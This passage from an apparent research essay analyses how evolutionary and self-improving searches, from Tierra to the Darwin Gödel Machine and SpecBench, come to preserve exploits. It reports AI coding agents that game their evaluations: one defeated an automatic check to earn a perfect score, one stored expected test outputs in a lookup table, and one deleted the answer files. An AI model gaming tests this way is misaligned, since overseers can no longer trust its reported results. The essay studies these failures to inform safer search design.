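| A Core War warrior that beats only one opponent | Only if its designer wanted all-round strength | Only if its designer wanted all-round strength |

The broader view is more useful to anyone who wants to use what a search produces, because the result may not suit their purposes whether it is called gaming or adaptation. Ray quotes Peter Cariani's warning that devices which develop their own criteria would not be useful for human purposes, because their criteria might diverge from ours.

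The classification can also change when the builder's purpose does. Ray proposed inserting useful code into Tierra's programs and rewarding each program with processor time according to how well its inserted code worked. If a program earned this reward by running its neighbour's code, that might look like an exploit. But Ray also suggested that sharing code this way could be a good technique for programming parallel computers, in which case the same behaviour would be a discovery.

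### Whether parasites helped or hindered innovation

Ray favours the theory that organisms diversify mainly by adapting to each other rather than to their physical surroundings. Tierra's sequence of parasites, resistant hosts and hyperparasites fits this theory. For instance, the hyperparasite's method of taking over processors would have gained it nothing without parasites.

He also tested the effect of parasites on diversity. He put self-copying programs of 20 different lengths into the memory and ran them for 30 million steps without mutation. Only the eight shortest lengths survived. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's. This is good evidence that a parasite can preserve variety, although he describes only one run of each kind. Because he had switched mutation off and required programs to copy themselves exactly,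 the experiment could not show whether parasites help create anything new.

Ray reports that parasites copy imprecisely and move pieces of code between programs, so evolution can continue without any other source of mutation once a community is complex enough. But hyperparasites then wiped out the parasites and left a more uniform population.

Tierra did not keep producing larger changes either. In long runs with the size-neutral setting, programs of 80 to 90 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within one or two million steps. After that, the dominant length varied, but Ray never saw a community move to substantially larger sizes. In other runs, which favoured short programs, evolution produced a copier of 22 instructions that needed 146 steps for its first copy, compared with the ancestor's 839.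 But some of those runs stopped improving at 27 or 30 instructions, so they had probably reached local optima.

The Core War experiments indirectly support the idea that opponents drive improvement, since warriors became more general as they faced a succession of earlier winners. The experiments do not show that a greater variety of opponents helps. Donaghy and Rastogi used the winners their models exchanged both as opponents and as parents for new warriors, so either use could explain the gains.

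A direct test would compare many runs of Tierra as Ray built it with runs in which programs cannot execute their neighbours' code. Both sets would start from the same ancestor and have the same mutation rate, and researchers would count the new kinds of program that persisted. If more kinds persisted under the original rules, closing the loophole that parasites use would reduce the diversity Tierra was meant to produce.

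## Whether an archive of stepping stones also preserves exploits

In Tierra, only programs still in memory could reproduce, so a trick stopped spreading when the system deleted the last program that used it. Other systems keep almost every working candidate as a possible parent, because even a poor one may be a stepping stone to a better one. Such an archive can store exploits as easily as legitimate solutions. Researchers now use these archives to breed language-model agents that can rewrite their own code, and they score the agents automatically with a benchmark.

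### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical proposal from 2003, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system breeds coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, write and run code. The language model stays the same throughout, and only the code around it changes, such as its tools and instructions. Each round has five steps:

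1. The program chooses a parent from the archive, which at first holds one simple agent.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on a coding benchmark.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the program adds it to the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

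The last step is a minimal criterion. A new agent also never replaces an old one, whereas in MAP-Elites a higher-scoring agent replaces the one in its cell.

The score matters when the program chooses parents. If α is the share of benchmark tasks an agent solves and n is the number of its working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. One that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no children gets about 0.047, so the program picks it as a parent about half as often. Once the stronger agent has ten children, its weight falls to 0.045, and the program becomes slightly more likely to pick the weaker one. The program never picks agents with a perfect score.

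Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, mainly because evolving those rules as well could take far more computation.

### What the archive contributed

The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks agents to fix reported faults in Python projects, and Polyglot sets exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts of the method removed:

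| Version | Best score, SWE-bench | Best score, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Archive, but only the best agent breeds | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive, but the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, and only the latest working agent breeds | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the full system beat the version without an archive by 27 points. That version doesn't keep even its best agent, so one bad change can set it back permanently. Building new agents only from the best one recovers about 17 of the 27 points, and also building from weaker agents adds the other 10. The best agent's line of descent included two drops in score, where a search that built only from the best agent would have abandoned that line. The comparison somewhat favours the full system, which cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, compared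 with $10,000 for the version without an archive.

There is reasonable evidence that most of the SWE-bench gain did not come from cheating. The model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, so it could have passed answers to the agents. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The best SWE-bench agent also solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, twice as much as the starting agent.

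The Polyglot gain is less certain. The evolved agent solved 38 per cent of a set of 50 tasks but only 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both. When the researchers ran both agents with two other language models, the evolved agent led by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. This can happen without any exploit, but it shows that selection can raise a score by more than it raises general ability.

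### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, each generation of self-improvement could make the resulting fault worse. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. In an appendix, they describe a separate 150-round run intended to stop the language model from claiming to have used tools it had not used.

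One agent earned a perfect score by defeating the automatic check instead of fixing the fault, as the recorded change to its code shows. The usual rule bars agents with perfect scores from becoming parents, but this agent's lower-scoring ancestors remained eligible. The rule was no defence against cheating, because it treats all perfect scores alike, whether or not the agent cheated. An agent that cheated its way to 95 per cent would have had nearly the highest possible weight in the selection of parents.

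The same archive held an agent that had scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. The cheating agent was only two changes away from the starting agent, so the cheat didn't need a long chain of stored stepping stones. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the code. The archive kept both cheating and non-cheating agents, but this case gives no reason to think it caused the cheating.

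### How an archive could help or harm

An archive could limit the damage from cheating by preserving lines of agents that don't cheat. If one line finds an exploit and ranks first, the archive still keeps the other lines' code and gives them some chance of reproducing. A researcher who later discovers the exploit can delete that line and continue from the rest, which isn't possible if the search stores only its latest agent.

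Someone still has to recognise the exploit before it can be deleted. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules of thumb. Its success relied heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

An archive could also do harm by keeping a half-finished exploit until a later agent completes it. Suppose an exploit takes two changes, and the first produces an agent that scores 30 per cent, down from its parent's 40. A search that breeds only from its best agent would abandon the weaker one. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule, if the parent has three working children and the weaker agent has none, the parent's weight is 0.067 and the weaker agent's is 0.119, so the program is nearly twice as likely to breed from the agent with the half-finished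 exploit.

The same mechanism allowed the best SWE-bench agent to emerge despite drops in score along the way. A weak agent's score and number of children don't indicate whether it is a step towards better programming or towards cheating.

In the same run, an archive might both make exploits more common and preserve more honest alternatives. Its effect also depends on the search it is compared with. A search that always changes its latest agent would also keep the half-exploit, and it would lose the honest parent. The concern that archives help exploits develop therefore applies mainly in comparison with searches that breed only from the best agents.

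### Successors that share more between lines

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to develop next by looking at the record of each agent's descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it pools the successes and failures of an agent's whole family to estimate a probability distribution for the family's success rate, then compares random draws from these distributions. This helps it find agents that score badly themselves but have good descendants.

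The same method would give a half-exploit credit for the cheat it led to. Suppose a half-exploit solves 20 of 50 tasks and its cheating child appears to solve 48 of 50. Together they have 68 successes in 100, compared with 40 in 100 for an honest family that has improved less. Random draws based on those records would nearly always favour the cheating family. This is a prediction from the rule, not an observed result, but it suggests that better methods for finding stepping stones could also find those that lead to exploits.

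*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also rewrite the procedure that produces improvements. It keeps the archive, and the system made little or no progress without it. In the main experiments, people still fixed the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents, but the researchers also explored letting the system improve the parent-selection rule. An agent that can change this rule might gain descendants without a higher benchmark score.

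In *Hyperagents*, the part of an agent that makes changes can also read the whole archive, including earlier agents and their results. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also reuses records of attempted tasks across lines. This sharing should spread useful methods faster, but it makes an archive less likely to protect honest lines, because an honest agent's descendants could adopt a trick from a cheating line outside their ancestry. Keeping the lines separate would slow the spread of both exploits and good ideas.

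Archives also guide searches for programs that solve an outside problem. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, place AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve among the systems that search with whole populations of programs. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, used a parent rule like the Darwin Gödel Machine's to evolve optimisers, which are programs that search for the lowest value of a mathematical function. They scored each run by

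(starting value − final value) / (starting value − best possible value)

If the best possible value is 0, an optimiser that goes from 100 to 40 scores 0.6. One that starts from a much worse guess of 1,000 and also ends at 40 scores 0.96, although its answer is no better. The agents could edit both the optimiser and the code that evaluated it, so they may have been able to game this score. A search that bred only from the best would adopt the trick at once, because a single change raises the score. This exploit would come from the scoring formula, whether or not the search had an archive.

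### The same tests with different searches

The closest existing comparison comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as writing a database or a compiler. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the written specification required. The researchers measured reward hacking as the score on the visible tests minus the score on the hidden ones.

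The experiments combined three coding agents with three kinds of search. The first, a tree search, stored earlier attempts and built on the one with the highest visible score. The second worked on a single line of attempts but kept the best so far, and the third always continued from the latest attempt.

No search method was consistently safest. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points under all three methods. With Codex, the tree search had the best hidden score, and the method that keeps the best result so far had the largest gap. With OpenCode, the tree search had the largest gap. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of search matters less than the underlying model's ability.

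An archive can preserve a genuine solution without the search using it. In one run, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. A later attempt stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table and looked them up, passing 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The tree search still held the genuine compiler but selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

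This evidence applies only indirectly to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose archive lets weak agents produce new ones. The tree search instead built on the highest scorer, so a low-scoring partial exploit had little chance to develop.

The gap between the scores also doesn't measure the number of exploits. Most of the failures that Zhao and colleagues examined came from features that worked separately but not together, and deliberate exploits were rare. Another compiler, written by Claude under human supervision and without this benchmark, had a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. An archive could therefore change the gap without changing how often agents cheat.

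### Separating the archive from the score

Srikanth and colleagues, who work at the same company as the SpecBench team, changed the score instead. Their system, AIDE², rewrites agents that do AI research. It always edits the best agent so far and scores each new one on data that the agent never sees. In an eight-day run, it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

The researchers then tested the agents on a different kind of task, speeding up small programs for graphics processors. They counted a case as reward hacking when a program ran faster in isolation but brought no matching gain inside a larger system. The rate fell from 55 per cent (about 21 of 38 cases) for the starting agent to 32 per cent (about 12) for the final one. An agent that people had developed over two years had a rate of 39 per cent.

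This shows that reward hacking can decrease in a search that builds only on its best candidates. It doesn't show that hiding the data caused the decrease, because Srikanth and colleagues ran no matching search with visible scores. The final agent also contained a reminder that unseen data would decide its score, and they could not identify which of the accepted changes mattered.

When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of features in combination, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points. A more complete score can therefore give agents information they lacked, but it doesn't guarantee that they can meet the harder requirements honestly.

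Another approach removes the benchmark from the search. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, which checks only that a changed agent has a valid structure and still runs. It then combines useful mechanisms from several exploratory agents instead of choosing one winner. Agents tested on benchmarks other than those they had started from averaged 73.3 per cent on SWE-bench and 69.3 per cent on Polyglot.

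ELITE does not use benchmark results in its search, so it does not favour agents that game the benchmark. It could still pass on a harmful change that satisfies the validity checks, much as Avida's organisms passed a separate test and then copied themselves faster. Its results show that coding agents can improve without selection by benchmark score, but do not measure how often such agents cheat.

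Archived scores can become outdated when the evaluator changes. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent. An improved reviewer could stop rewarding an old exploit, but if the archive kept the old score, the system would keep selecting the exploiting agent as a parent. The system would therefore need to retest stored agents whenever the reviewer changed.

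### A comparison that would settle it

A direct test would run the same agents with the same flawed scorer under three kinds of search. One would create new agents from the whole archive using the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule, another only from the best agent, and the third only from the latest. Each would produce the same number of new agents at about the same cost. The agents would see the scoring code in only half the runs, to separate the effect of the archive from the effect of exposing the scorer.

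The researchers would plant two flaws in the scorer. An agent could exploit one with a single change that raised its score. Exploiting the other would take two changes, the first of which would lower the score. If archives help exploits develop, breeding from the whole archive should find the two-step exploit more often than breeding from the best, and the difference should be much smaller for the one-step exploit. If both exploits were equally common under every search, the flawed score would be the main cause.

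The researchers would have to count invented exploits separately from inherited ones. If one agent invents an exploit and 20 descendants inherit it, 21 agents use it, but it is one discovery. Counting only the agents that use an exploit would make an archive look worse because it stores more agents. They would also need to inspect code changes, since honest mistakes can also cause a gap between visible and hidden scores.

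To test whether the archive protects agents without exploits, researchers would follow each run for a fixed number of rounds after the first exploit appeared, then use hidden tests to find the best agent that did not cheat. If lineages without exploits kept improving under the archive but died out under the other searches, the archive would have protected them. If the old agents without exploits survived but produced no new descendants, the archive would have served only as a backup.

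A small experiment could easily mislead. If 6 of 10 archive runs and 2 of 10 best-only runs found an exploit, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. With the same proportions in 20 runs of each, it would arise by chance about one time in 45. At 20 runs each, comparing three kinds of search, each with visible and hidden scoring code, would take 120 runs. With 80 new agents per run and Zhang and colleagues' estimate of $5 to test one agent on 60 Polyglot tasks, testing would cost about $48,000, roughly twice the cost of their single SWE-bench run.

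## How one simulator fault fares under four kinds of selection

Testing archives of coding agents costs tens of thousands of dollars, but an invented example and simple arithmetic can show how a single fault might spread under different selection rules. Suppose a two-legged robot has 15 seconds to walk in a simulator. Robots that actually walk end between 0 and 5 metres from the start, a realistic range judging by Lehman and Stanley's walking experiment. But the simulator has a fault. If two parts of the robot overlap in a certain way, the software pushes them apart so hard that the robot lands 20 to 120 metres away. The designer wants the robot to walk and doesn't know about the fault.

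### Selecting for distance

If the score is distance, the first robot to trigger the fault beats every robot that walks, because even the shortest throw goes four times as far as the longest walk. Selection then favours whichever of its descendants fly furthest, and the population's distances rise towards 120 metres. Better walkers would not change this, since even the best gait in Lehman and Stanley's experiment covered less than 20 metres.

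The designer's main protection is that the search may never find the fault. If one new robot in 100,000 triggers it by chance, a search that tests 250,000 robots has about a 92 per cent chance of finding it.

### Selecting for novelty

Suppose novelty search scores each robot by its mean distance from its three nearest neighbours, the descriptor is distance from the start, and the archive holds a legitimate result at every half metre from 0 to 5. A robot that exploits the fault and lands at 20 metres is 15, 15.5 and 16 metres from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 15.5. A robot that sets a legitimate record of 5.5 metres is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from its neighbours and scores 1.0. Novelty search therefore also favours the fault at first.

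Repeating the same throw soon stops paying. If the archive stores each one, a second robot at 20 metres scores 10.2, a third scores 5 and a fourth scores nothing. But robots can land elsewhere in the range. If the stored landings are s metres apart, a robot that lands midway between two of them is s/2 from each and 3s/2 from the next nearest, so its novelty is

(s/2 + s/2 + 3s/2) / 3 = 5s/6

This falls to 1.0, the score of the honest record, when s is 1.2. The fault therefore scores higher until its range has an entry about every 1.2 metres, or about 84 entries in all. After that, walking half a metre further than any earlier robot scores higher than another throw.

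Eighty-four entries would be few for a search that tests hundreds of thousands of robots, but the number could be much larger with another descriptor. If the descriptor is the robot's position on the ground and the fault can throw it in any direction, the landing zone is a ring with 560 times the area that robots cover without the fault. With entries in a square grid, a similar calculation gives about 54,000 entries before progress without the fault is rewarded more than using it.

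The exact novelty formula matters much less. Lehman and Stanley averaged squared distances. In the one-dimensional case, this would raise the novelty of the first throw from 15.5 to about 240, but the number of entries needed would rise only from 84 to about 89, because squaring also makes the reward fall faster as the gaps close.

The archive still holds the robots that the fault threw, even after the search stops favouring them. A designer who picks the final robot by distance, as Lehman and Stanley did, will pick one that landed near 120 metres.

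### Selecting within cells

Suppose MAP-Elites sorts the robots into ten cells by how much of the trial they spend with a foot on the ground, and keeps the robot that travels furthest in each cell. If the fault works only when no foot ever touches the ground, a robot that exploits it takes the zero-contact cell and robots that walk normally keep the other nine. MAP-Elites chooses parents evenly from the cells, so only about one in ten new robots has a parent that exploits the fault, however far that parent travelled. If the fault works at any level of contact, robots that exploit it take all ten cells and no normal walkers remain as parents.

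Which of these happens could depend on when the robot triggers the fault. A robot that triggers it immediately spends almost no time with a foot on the ground, while one that first walks for 12 of the 15 seconds would belong in a high-contact cell. If evolution can delay the throw, the fault can spread from one cell to the rest.

Even when a descriptor perfectly separates robots that exploit the fault from those that don't, the exploiting robots can still fill most of the grid. If the grid has ten cells for distance from the start, each 12 metres wide, the other robots keep the first cell because no exploiting robot lands there. Exploiting robots fill the remaining nine cells, so they supply nine out of ten parents.

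A fault that occurs occasionally causes a different problem. Suppose a robot usually walks 3 metres, but in one run out of 100 the fault throws it 60. If MAP-Elites tests the robot once and the throw happens in that run, it records 60 metres. Averaging five runs reduces the error but doesn't remove it. About one such robot in 20 would be thrown at least once in its five runs, and its average would usually be (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 60) / 5, or 14.4 metres, which is still farther than any robot walks without the fault. The median of those five runs would be 3 metres.

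Even ordinary noise can change the size of a collection. In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020), testing each candidate once produced a collection of 2,937 solutions, compared with 1,957 for five tests and 1,841 for ten. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) keeps several solutions in each cell and uses them to estimate how good a solution really is, so one lucky run counts for less. Its tests used the same kind of noise for every solution, whereas a simulator fault affects only the robots that trigger it.

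### Selection by a person

Someone watching the robots would probably reject one that suddenly flew across the screen. But if a selector notices nine out of ten faulty robots, the chance of letting at least one through over 20 showings is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

One mistake need not ruin the search, because the robot's offspring are likely to have the same fault and give the selector more chances to notice it. If those chances were independent, the selector would miss five in a row once in 100,000 times. But they may not be independent, because a throw that looks like a graceful leap could fool the same person every time.

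The selector also needs to see how the robot moves. A robot that ends 20 metres away after 15 seconds has averaged 1.3 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace for a person. Someone who saw only the distances could easily take it for the best walker so far.

### Faults that evolution has found

A real fault much like the invented one occurred in a reconstruction of Sims's block creatures. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe creatures that "exploded" in a commercial physics engine. The engine usually advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds, and some creatures moved too violently for it to calculate the forces at that step size. Errors built up until the body parts flew off in random directions.

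Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings and stopped testing any creature that caused too many. They also looked for impossibly high speeds. They expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need such checks, because every physics engine they tried became unstable in some situations.

In the invented example, an imperfect check would help some methods much more than others. If it caught every robot that landed more than 30 metres away, the fault's range of landing distances would shrink from 100 metres to 10, and novelty search under the one-dimensional descriptor would stop favouring the fault after only about 8 entries. A search for distance would still rank a 30-metre throw above a 5-metre walk. In the foot-contact grid, faulty robots would still occupy every cell they could reach.

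Lehman and colleagues describe other faults that evolutionary searches exploited:

| Simulation or game | What triggered the fault | What the candidate gained |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimming creatures | Twitching small body parts quickly | Unrealistic speed, from errors in calculating motion |
| Sims's jumping creatures | Knocking two corners of the body together | A launch into the air |
| Nick Cheney's soft robots | Having a body of only a few cells | A fast, vibrating drift across the ground |
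| Robert Feldt's aircraft brakes | Applying a force too large for the computer to store | A recorded force of zero and a perfect score |
| The video game NERO | Wiggling against a wall | The ability to walk up it |
| The Atari game Q\*bert | Finishing the first level in a particular sequence | Nearly a million points, when the record was about 24,000 |

To save computing time, Cheney's simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which were assumed to be more stable. Robots evolved tiny bodies, and the long steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the software detected a collision. The software then pushed the cells out with a force that required no effort from the robot. The researchers raised the minimum body size, changed the time-step calculation and increased the damping when a robot touched the ground.

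All these searches rewarded a score or success at a task, so we can only infer how the faults would fare under other kinds of selection. Feldt's fault gives a perfect score but produces only one new value, a force of zero. If novelty search used that force as its descriptor, it would stop rewarding the fault after a few examples. The Q\*bert fault would make the range of descriptor values about 40 times as wide if the descriptor were the final score, but might add no new values if it were the character's position on the screen.

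NERO's wall-climbers would be difficult to distinguish from other robots by final position, since a robot that climbs over a wall can end up in the same place as one that walks around it. An archive of final positions could therefore include climbers in every part of the arena without showing that any robot had climbed. A descriptor that recorded height during the run would distinguish them, but a designer is unlikely to include one without already suspecting that robots can climb walls.

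Some faults would spread beyond one cell of the grid whatever the behaviour descriptor, because they change the test itself. In an automated program-repair experiment that Lehman and colleagues also describe, one candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and its peers.

### Whether anyone would notice

Several of these faults produced behavior that anyone watching would notice, such as a robot walking up a wall or the cheating creatures in a "bloopers" video linked from Sims's website. Feldt had less evidence, but he became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions to a hard problem appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and then examined the physics. A sudden jump in success can therefore be a useful warning, although it can also mean that the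 problem was easier than expected.

Mouret (2017) points out that simulators made for video games need to look accurate but don't need to be physically accurate, and that their makers mostly optimise them for speed. A person judging by eye may be least likely to notice the errors that remain in such a simulator, because its makers had no reason to remove errors that players would not see.

The documented cases probably make faults look easier to detect than they are, because researchers can report only the ones they noticed. Faults can also go unnoticed despite long use. People had played Q\*bert for decades, but according to Lehman and colleagues, even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug that produced the record score.

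### The comparison nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have tested one known simulator fault under all four kinds of selection. One of Lehman and colleagues' accounts of searches that exposed bugs or got round restrictions involves MAP-Elites, but the physics was not at fault. Researchers had disabled a robot's gripper and expected the robot only to push a box around. The search found ways to strike the box that forced the gripper open, letting the robot carry the box to many more places. Because the aim was to move the box to as many places as possible, this one trick let the search reach a large part of the grid.

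The nearest comparison is *Improving Evolvability of Morphologies and Controllers of Developmental Soft-Bodied Robots* (2015), which compared novelty search with selection by a distance score. The researchers evolved swimming and walking creatures, each with two kinds of muscle control, and ran each method 20 times in each of the four settings. Novelty search often found good creatures sooner, but its lead after 2,000 generations was statistically significant only for swimmers with the simpler muscle control.

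The descriptor was the creature's final position. On land, creatures could vary this almost only by moving horizontally, so the researchers expected novelty to nearly match distance. The advantage of novelty search did shrink there. In the invented example, the two rules also agree at first, because the longest throws are the most unusual.

Only two runs failed to produce a repeating movement, and both had selected for distance. One ended with a tall creature that fell over, and the other with a swimmer that contracted once and coasted. Such failures were possible only with the more complex muscle control, which each method used in 40 runs. Two failures against none could easily arise by chance. The researchers had also waited for each body to settle under gravity before measuring its walk, and had given a fitness of zero to bodies that never settled. The study therefore provides little evidence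 of how either method would handle a fault that nobody had repaired.

Researchers could run the missing comparison using a fault they already know how to repair. They could, for example, restore the old time-step rule in Cheney's simulator, evolve robots in it under each kind of selection, and then rerun every stored robot in the repaired version. A robot that drifted across the ground only in the faulty version would have moved because of the fault. By repeating this check throughout each search, they could test whether the share of new candidates that exploit the fault rises and then falls under novelty search, as expected from the arithmetic, while staying high under selection for distance.
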